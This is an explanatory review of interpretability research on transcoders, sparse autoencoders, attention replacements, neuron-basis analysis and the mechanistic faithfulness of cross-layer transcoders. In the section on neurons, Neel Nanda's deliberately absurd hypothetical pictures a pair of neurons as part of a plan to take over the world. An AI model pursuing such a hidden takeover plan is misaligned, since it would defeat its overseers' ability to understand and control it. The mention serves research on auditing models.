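Attribution to pairs of features doesn't require SAEs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a method that finds the features on which queries and keys interact. The method needs no training, and therefore no learned dictionary, but it covers only attention and doesn't provide a graph from the prompt to the answer.

### Replacing the attention layers

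A more thorough solution would be to train a readable substitute for attention, as transcoders are for MLPs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried this early on and described the work in *Progress on Attention*, a report they ask readers to treat like informal remarks at a lab meeting. Their replacement layer had many simple heads. Some were interpretable, and a few appeared to perform induction, but the team couldn't resolve difficulties in training. They thought the approach could probably be made to work, though not easily.

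Researchers made more progress with multi-token transcoders. Each feature reads from one position and writes to another, carrying information along a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. In an 18-layer model, the researchers compared these transcoders with a version that limited each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread a single attention behaviour over several heads, much as they spread concepts over several neurons, so explaining one head may explain only a fragment of the behaviour. However, multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers have the same limitation. Jermyn and colleagues added these SAEs to attribution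 graphs and found them less useful than they had hoped, because one could often guess the new features from the old graph.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces an attention layer with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), a large set of much simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper reports that Lorsa recovers cleaner and more specific versions of known behaviours, including induction heads and the successor heads that continue sequences such as days of the week.

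Combined with transcoders for the MLPs, Lorsa forms what its developers call a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* credits this extension to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that anyone can now generate attribution graphs this way for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each attention unit appears as its own node, and the interface lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention. In principle, a reader of the Aunt Sally graph could see both what the model copied and why it attended there.

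"Complete" refers to the kinds of layer the substitute covers, and it can still have reconstruction errors in all of them. The two Neuronpedia announcements give no error figures or graph scores, which would be especially useful because Kamath and colleagues rejected their own attention substitutes over accumulating errors. Even if Lorsa works at 1.7 billion parameters, it may not avoid that problem in a model as large as Haiku.

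Researchers can also change the original model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes additional training that makes most attention connections exactly zero. The researchers built attribution graphs with CLTs and counted how many attention components they needed to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. For the sparse model, they needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than for the ordinary GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On one prompt, the sparse model used five heads for a task that took more than forty in the ordinary model. Connections that are zero need no attribution, which also saves computation. But the graphs explain the retrained model, so using them to explain the ordinary GPT-2 would require showing that the additional training did not change how it solves the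 task.

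## Whether learned features are the right units

Even an attribution graph that left nothing out could mislead if its nodes didn't correspond to real parts of the model. A neuron is part of the model, which computes its activation on every run, but a feature belongs to an auxiliary network. That network's training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features, and doesn't test whether the original model works with the same units. Several experiments suggest that the features researchers find depend partly on the size of the dictionary and the random values used to start its training. Some researchers have therefore gone back to using neurons as their units of analysis.

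### Features that are too specific

Feature splitting means that a dictionary has many specific features where a person would expect one general feature. The "say X" features in attribution graphs are an example. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature, which would be active on all twelve. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and larger cross-layer transcoders had more specific features than smaller ones.

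Each of these features may still represent something a person could name, such as one kind of context that calls for "during". But a researcher who wants to know why the model produced "during" usually wants to find the general step. A smaller CLT's features would be more general, but they would capture less of the computation.

Splitting can lead to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's work and leaves a hole in it. The result might be a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion", with decoder vectors $\mathbf{v}_{L}$ and $\mathbf{v}_{lion}$. If both have activation 1 on "lion", together they write $\mathbf{v}_{L}+\mathbf{v}_{lion}$. Training can get the same result from a single feature by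 changing its decoder vector to

$$\mathbf{v}'_{lion} = \mathbf{v}_{lion} + \mathbf{v}_{L}$$

and leaving the general feature inactive on this word. The reconstruction is as good as before. The penalty falls from about $2\lambda$ to about $\lambda$, since each strongly active feature costs roughly $\lambda$.

Suppose an acronym prompt contains the word "Lion". The model may use the fact that it begins with L, just as it would for "London", but the graph would show a "begins with L" feature only on "London". A researcher could easily conclude that the model treats the two words differently. Neither the completeness score nor the replacement score would reveal this mistake, because the dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly and no error node appears.

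Supernodes, which are groups of features, are a partial remedy. A researcher can put all the "during" features into one group, and can add the "lion" feature to a group for initial L after recognising what it contributes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Grouping also makes it harder to tell whether a mechanism is general, because two prompts that lead to "during" may activate different features, and whether their graphs show the same mechanism then depends on how the researcher grouped those features. Some features fit their supernode's label only loosely. In a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the supernode for Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

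Ameisen and colleagues expect that a real solution will need dictionaries with several levels of generality. They mention two proposed methods, Matryoshka SAEs, which contain small dictionaries of general features inside larger ones, and meta-SAEs, which are used to look for what the features of an existing SAE have in common. In March 2025 the team said only that the Matryoshka variants "may help".

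### Labels that are nearly right

A feature's label is a person's guess from examples, and it is hard to check because nobody can look at every text on which the feature might be active. Arithmetic is an exception. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activations of features on every addition problem with two-digit numbers, which describes these features completely within that domain. The plots revealed numerous mistakes in the labels the team had given the same features from ordinary text. For example, the researchers had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that followed the points where it was active. The feature was actually active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, as in 36 + 59, and not for other sums ending in 5, such as 37 + 58.

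The mistake may look trivial, but it hides a step that the computation can't do without. Before the threshold, a feature that reads directly from the two numbers $x$ and $y$ adds a contribution from each, so its pre-activation has the form $h(x,y) = p(x) + q(y)$. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be above it too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum is 4 or 6, so no feature can recognise a sum in one step. The model needs an intermediate step, which features such as "6 + 9" provide by acting as entries in a lookup table. With the wrong label, the graph would appear to show the model reading off the last digit of the sum directly.

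The team also had trouble telling apart features that represent rough magnitudes at different scales. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers, but only because those numbers were common in the text. Outside arithmetic, there is no complete plot to correct such errors. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for something like refusal, where a model may have dozens of features that differ only by degrees. They also found that imperfect labels were good enough to reveal significant structure. This is a fair defence of using the method for exploration, but a weaker one for someone who needs to know exactly which requests a "refusal" feature covers.

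### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

A dictionary starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If features were already parts of the model before training found them, the seed should make little difference. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The SAEs differed only in their seeds. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

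The features of an SAE have no natural order, so the researchers paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to make their average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, and both cosines were at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

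As Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the small model, the share of unmatched features fell only slowly. On average, about 35 per cent of the features in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so some features might remain unique no matter how many SAEs they trained.

Some of these unmatched features had good explanations, although features that appeared in more of the SAEs tended to be easier to explain. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trains a single dictionary therefore probably misses interpretable features that another seed would have produced.

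Some kinds of SAE depend less on the seed. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared more than 90 per cent of their features. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the activations, as Dunefsky's transcoders did. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs trained with this penalty overlap more. Their low figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active per token and which they describe as the state of the art. They also found that overlap fell as the number of features grew, so training method and size each explain part of the difference.

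Anthropic's CLTs are a different kind of network, with far more features than any SAE in this study, so the study's percentages don't apply to them directly. The CLTs' size suggests less overlap between the features learned from different seeds. Longer training increased overlap in the study and could offset some of that reduction.

High overlap between seeds would not show that the features are the right units either. The sparsity penalty favours absorption whatever the seed, so two dictionaries could both learn a feature for American cities that fails to activate on the same two cities. Sharing a seed can also make dictionaries agree for reasons that have little to do with the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped another group match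 features between neighbouring layers.

Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and then verify claims such as "the model will never lie." Paulo and Belrose found evidence against this hope. They recommend treating an SAE as one useful way among many to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. An attribution graph can still be informative. For example, two dictionaries might divide the route from "Digital" to "DAG" into different features but both show that the first letter of the word matters. Drawing conclusions from a missing feature is riskier, because another seed might have produced it.

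### Features in models with random weights

A sharper test applies an SAE to a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced a model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, trained SAEs on the residual stream, and compared the features with those from the trained model. In some versions they kept the trained embeddings, and in another they used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the embeddings held no information about which token it was.

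They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text, then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. By this common measure, features from the random network, which can't predict text, looked about as interpretable as features from the trained one.

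An SAE can learn a feature that is active on a particular word even in a random network, because the network turns that word into the same starting vector each time. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers largely preserve the sparse structure of language, or even add to it. If so, one could argue that the SAE correctly describes the little that a random network does.

The researchers also looked for a measure that would separate the two cases. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

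$$H = -\sum_{t} p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in the examples that activate it most. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, or 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models it tended to be lower and showed no such rise.

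So SAEs do seem to find something in trained models that is absent from random ones, and the usual score does not detect it. Earlier work fits this reading. In one study, such scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia models. Another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare on the board the way most words are in text.

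For circuit tracing, the result mainly weakens the argument that a feature must be real because it has a clear label. A random network could also have a clear "digital" feature, but it would not complete the acronym. Evidence that the model uses a feature has to come from the feature's effect on later steps.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

SAEs and transcoders assume that each feature has a single direction, and that a concept becomes stronger as the model's activations move further along it. But Paulo and Belrose cite research suggesting that language models also have features that no set of separate directions can represent properly. They offer this as one possible reason why training with different random seeds produces different dictionaries.

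A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model represents a quantity that repeats, such as the time of day, as a point on a circle with coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A feature whose encoder vector points towards angle $\varphi$ is active when

$$\cos(\theta - \varphi) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. With $\tau = 0.9$, the feature covers an arc of about 52 degrees, so at least seven features are needed to cover the circle. Each will probably look interpretable, for instance as "early morning" or "late evening". But the boundaries between them are arbitrary. Turning all seven by the same angle would give an equally good dictionary with different features, and neither dictionary would contain the circle.

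A graph drawn with such features would show many separate nodes where the model performs one operation, such as turning the circle to add three hours. Because the edges are linear, a researcher who recognises that the seven features belong together can add up their contributions and treat them as a group. The overlapping features for rough magnitudes that Ameisen and colleagues had trouble with when studying addition could also be pieces of a continuous quantity, although the labelling errors alone don't establish this.

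### Tracing circuits through neurons

One way to avoid the many questions that learned dictionaries raise is to do without them. Ameisen and colleagues said in their original paper that neurons could replace CLT features in the rest of the procedure and still yield useful insights.

Arora, Wu and colleagues, researchers associated with the organisation Transluce, have since made the case for neurons. They report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features, and they built a method that uses gradients to trace circuits through neurons. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. They also studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented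 the intermediate step from city to state, and the researchers could change the model's answer by steering them.

The next-token results in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* support the same general conclusion. Neurons also have practical advantages. They require no trained dictionary, so there is no seed to choose and no sparsity penalty that could cause absorption. A graph that includes every neuron needs no error nodes for the MLP layers. Retraining the language model would produce different neurons, but they would belong to a different model rather than provide a second description of the same one.

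Neurons have the same problems as features with frozen attention patterns and with units that matter because something switched them off. A person still has to label the neurons and decide which ones belong together. Using neurons also brings back the nonlinearity that transcoders removed. One neuron's influence on another through a third depends on how active the third already is, so a gradient accurately describes that influence only for small changes.

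OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025) changes the model itself by training it so that most of its weights are zero. Each neuron then interacts with few others, so circuits have fewer edges and are easier to follow without an auxiliary dictionary. However, as with the sparse version of GPT-2, these circuits explain only the specially trained model.

### The claim that neurons are already readable

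Researchers originally abandoned neurons as units because most of them seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American AI startup, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, although he had helped to establish the view. A paper he co-wrote in 2020 presented a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 as a mixture of unrelated concepts because it responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both.

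He argues more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. If superposition were at work, the smaller versions should instead have packed unrelated concepts together to save space.

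For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in such models can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, and Cammarata assesses each of these "poles" separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron acquires related uses as it develops. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

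Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that his rough figure of 90 per cent depends on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. In small samples that he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 per cent. He considered leaving out an overall figure, but early readers felt lost without one.

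Some of the excitement about the essay came from comparing the 90 per cent with a figure of 1.7 per cent from 2023, when Cammarata worked on automated explanations of neurons at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The older figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model, and came from weaker tools and a different criterion. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a better comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Because the model was the same, most of the apparent gain must come from better tools, a more generous definition, or both.

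Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2024 paper on transcoders, thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Whether the cat and car neuron counts as having a single meaning depends on the definition. It still detects both cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature, according to a 30 October revision of the essay reported in HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026).

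Two technical studies followed in November 2026, and both replace the question of what a neuron "means" with one that is easier to test. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper from Goodfire, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results don't directly check the 90 per cent figure. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run, and the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then grouped the cases in which a neuron is active by its role in the surrounding circuit. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

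They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron also responded to Utah. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The descriptions capture much of what the neurons do when they are most active, but they are less precise for weaker activations.

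Even the strongest activations may be too many for a person to read. If 7.8 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in a model the size of GPT-2 XL were needed, that would be about 24,000 neurons per token. Anthropic's largest CLT for Haiku had 235 active features per token. A circuit for one narrow task can be much smaller, such as the 100 neurons for verb agreement, but dictionaries still give shorter descriptions.

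In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, so making the model get the fact wrong requires changing many of them. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which suggests that a distributed computation can still be readable.

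Nanda's other objection would hold even if all these percentages were right. He doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can ever guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but someone reading them wouldn't learn about the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and researchers can't tell from a description of each neuron's main job which pairs do something that neither neuron does alone.

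## When the substitute reaches the same output by another mechanism

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a substitute takes the same steps as the original model. It matters most when someone wants to know how the model reached an answer, for instance whether it worked the answer out or remembered it. An unfaithful substitute may then suggest the wrong mechanism even though its outputs all match the model's.

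Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks that researchers, himself included, introduced this problem almost without noticing when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) explains that SAEs describe what a model's activations contain. That description is valid if the features are readable and add up to the activations, even if it is awkward to use. Transcoders describe how one set of activations produces the next. This description can be readable and accurately predict the activations on ordinary text, yet still be wrong about how the model computes them.

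### Faithfulness and three weaker tests

Ameisen and colleagues point out that even zero reconstruction error on the training text would not guarantee faithfulness, because the substitute might have learned a different function that happens to match the original on that text. For example, $x$ and $x^2$ are equal at 0 and 1, but at 2 they give 2 and 4.

Output agreement is a weaker test because it compares only the final predictions, and it is easy to read too much into it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) looks for circuits in models of four sizes and reports that the substitute for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, matched the original on 98.7 per cent of tokens. The paper concludes that a poor decomposition can't explain why it found no "extractive" circuits at that size. But the original could have such a circuit even if the substitute reaches the same tokens without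 one.

Agreement on new and unusual inputs is a better test, and it would separate $x$ from $x^2$, but it doesn't establish faithfulness. Georg Lange, who works on CLTs, gives the example of two models that multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers match on every problem, however unusual. To see the difference, one has to change an intermediate result and watch what happens, which is why Ameisen and colleagues define faithfulness by how the substitute and the original model respond to perturbations.

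They hoped their CLTs would stay reasonably faithful because the training text was varied and the CLT had to match the output of every MLP layer, not just the model's final answer. Olah makes a similar point about transcoders in general, using sorting algorithms as an analogy. If two sorting programs must have matching memory after every step, they probably use the same algorithm. However, even a very small network can show that this safeguard is incomplete for CLTs.

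### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study listed at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, grew out of a one-week research sprint in which Lange took part. The researchers built a network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has no attention, only two MLP layers that add their outputs to a residual stream. The first layer has four neurons:

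$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ is +1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If the values are the other way round, $f$ is 1, and if $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. The sum $e+f$ is therefore 1 when the first XOR is true, and $g+h$ does the same for the second. The single neuron in the next layer combines them:

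$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

| Inputs | $e+f$ | $g+h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \neq b$, $c \neq d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a \neq b$, $c = d$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a = b$, $c \neq d$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a = b$, $c = d$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row covers four of the 16 possible inputs. Each of the nine values, from $a$ to $i$, has its own direction in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

The researchers then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, using about two active features per input. The second layer's features never became active, because the first layer's features wrote the value of $i$ directly.

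The first layer used eight features, which together formed a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true. The other four each detected that one XOR was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values. An attribution graph made with this CLT would show $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ leading directly to the answer, and $e$ to $h$ as unused by-products.

One can see that a single step is enough by writing out a version of the shortcut:

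$$i = \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$
$$\qquad +\; \text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3).$$

Each term equals 1 on one of the four true cases and 0 on the other 15 inputs. The trained features have different weights, but this formula shares their main property of not using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

Suppose the input is $a=+1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=+1$. In the original network, $e$ and $h$ are both 1, so $i$ is 1. Setting $e$ to 0 before the second layer changes $i$ to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. In the one-step formula, $i$ stays at 1 after the same change. The reconstruction error is zero for both, so it does not reveal this difference.

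The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders on the network. Their reconstruction was perfect too, but the second-layer transcoder read only $e$ to $h$ and was active only when the whole expression was true, like the real neuron. A per-layer transcoder has to compute a layer's output from that layer's input. A CLT can produce the right output for layer 2 from information available at layer 1, so it can match the network's output at every layer while using a different mechanism.

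One commenter on the original write-up wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the network give different answers. Inputs other than +1 and −1 should work. For example, when $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original network gives $e=2$ and hence $i=1$, while all four terms of the one-step formula are 0. The commenter added that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs. Lange liked the proposed test and thought it might also work in real language models, but he replied with the multiplication example because he considers faithfulness a stronger requirement.

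Another commenter asked whether the circuit matters, given that a single layer can compute this function. Lange answered that a CLT is meant to teach people how the original model solved the task, not to reconstruct perfectly, and the original used two steps. Their disagreement is partly about purpose. The shortcut is enough for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers on the 16 inputs, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network computes intermediate results.

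### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

Nothing in a CLT's training rewards the original's intermediate steps. Training rewards accuracy and few active features, and the way it counts features makes shortcuts cheap. The sparsity penalty for a feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes vectors of length $r$ to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

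$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N},$$

so writing to four layers doubles the length rather than quadrupling it. The tanh function in the penalty then flattens even this increase. Suppose a feature that writes to one layer has a value of 2 inside the tanh. It costs $\lambda\tanh(2) \approx 0.964\lambda$. If it also writes an equally long vector to a second layer, it costs $\lambda\tanh(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.993\lambda$. The extra decoder adds about $0.029\lambda$, whereas a separate feature in the second layer, equally active, would add $0.964\lambda$, about 33 times as much.

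The sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active on an input, not on how many the dictionary contains. A long lookup table therefore incurs little penalty as long as each input uses only one or two entries. This can make the shortcut attractive even though shallow networks usually need many more units than deep ones to compute the same function.

The table must fit into the dictionary. If the toy network checked $n$ pairs of inputs instead of two, the expression would be true in $2^n$ cases. With 20 pairs, a table with one feature per case would need more than a million features to represent one simple rule. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in realistic settings, where the CLT might have to keep the intermediate steps.

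They consider it especially promising to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that writing to $N$ layers counts $N$ times. They had not tried this when they wrote up the sprint. Hansen, who commented on the work, had experimented with it a little while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models. It made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers, and it made the coefficient inside the tanh harder to set. The flattening of the tanh may explain why it made so little difference. In the example above, adding the lengths separately would put 4 inside the tanh and raise the penalty to only about $0.999\lambda$, still far less than the penalty for using a second feature.

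Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. For a model with 80 layers, a window of five would need at most 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of 3,240, so training would also take much less compute. A feature could still skip steps within the window, though. The researchers also suggest rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons in the same layer, or penalising a CLT for using far more features in early layers than in late ones. That penalty could make a CLT learn spurious features for a layer that does very little.

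### Copenhagen and Denmark

Collapsing several layers into one feature is also the purpose of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the benefit and the risk with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with Denmark. A graph made with per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaces them all with features in layer 1, so a reader no longer has to work through seven nodes that all mean "Copenhagen".

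In the per-layer graph, though, some of the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the interaction also takes place in the original model, its absence from the CLT graph is a case of mechanistic unfaithfulness.

A feature that writes to ten layers may represent one piece of information that the model keeps amplifying, or it may skip nine layers of computation that the model actually performs. The two cases look the same in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The study of the Boolean network proposes telling them apart in the original model by blocking the later layer from reading what the earlier layer wrote. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same information, but it should fail if the later layer transforms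 an intermediate result, as in the Boolean network. If the earlier layer writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the later layer's output, that also suggests the two are probably not amplifying the same information.

### Signs of collapse in language models

No one knows the true circuit in a real language model, so the researchers tested for two effects they would expect if CLTs moved computation into early layers. In GPT-2 small, they trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer and settings that gave around 12 to 15 active features per layer on average. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders, which the researchers trained jointly to keep the comparison fair, had similar numbers in every layer.

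The researchers then made attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, using a public cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. For each graph, they calculated what share of the positive edge total came from features up to a given layer. This share grew roughly in proportion to depth with the per-layer transcoders, but with the CLT, features in the first two layers contributed nearly all of the total.

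The number of prompts in this second comparison is 60 in the write-up's text but 45 in the graph's caption. According to the text, the prompts were split equally between memorised passages, prompts written for the purpose and sentences from the internet, which would mean 20 or 15 of each. The curve is so lopsided that 15 prompts probably wouldn't change the overall pattern, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about its exact shape.

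The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled, because the Gemma dictionaries came from different teams and may differ in more than their architecture. Neither comparison shows that the CLTs are unfaithful, because a CLT that only merged repeated amplification into single features would also have more active features in the early layers, and more of its contributions would come from those layers. The conference abstract still calls the evidence from language models "preliminary", which seems right.

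### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The same researchers also examined a case in which the two kinds of transcoder suggest different mechanisms. The MIT licence, a short legal text included with a lot of software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. It may have simply memorised the licence, or it may also use its general knowledge of English.

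The graph from the per-layer transcoders suggests that the model uses its ordinary grammar, with a correction from memory. One group of late features promotes any form of the word "sell", including "sold" and "sale". Another is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs of that kind. Together they favour "sell". The first group responds to the construction "and/or" and to the context of a software licence, and a few direct connections from words typical of the licence may represent memorisation.

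The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another active on every comma in this list of verbs. But these features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify individual tokens or are active nearly everywhere. The researchers looked for a counterpart to the present-tense group and found none. Someone with only this graph would conclude that the model recites the licence from memory.

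The researchers have some evidence that the present-tense group is not just an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Moderately suppressing the features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The same change shifted predictions to forms such as "publishing" and "licensing" in a licence the researchers had made up, so the features can't be just part of the model's memory of the MIT licence.

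This doesn't settle which account of the original prompt is right. The model might know how to use present-tense verbs in general and still rely on memory here. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be correct and the per-layer graph could contain spurious intermediate steps. One commenter found the case study unconvincing because it might show only that this CLT happened to miss one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that missing such features is the problem, since the penalty encourages it, and that the team was working on more cases. Until there are more, the licence example is evidence that the choice of substitute can change the conclusion, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

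### A transcoder that memorises on its own

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah shows this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list, which needs two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

For an input of 0.4, the first neuron gives 0.4 and the second gives 0, while for −0.4 the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. A transcoder trained on random lists with many zero entries finds these neurons easily.

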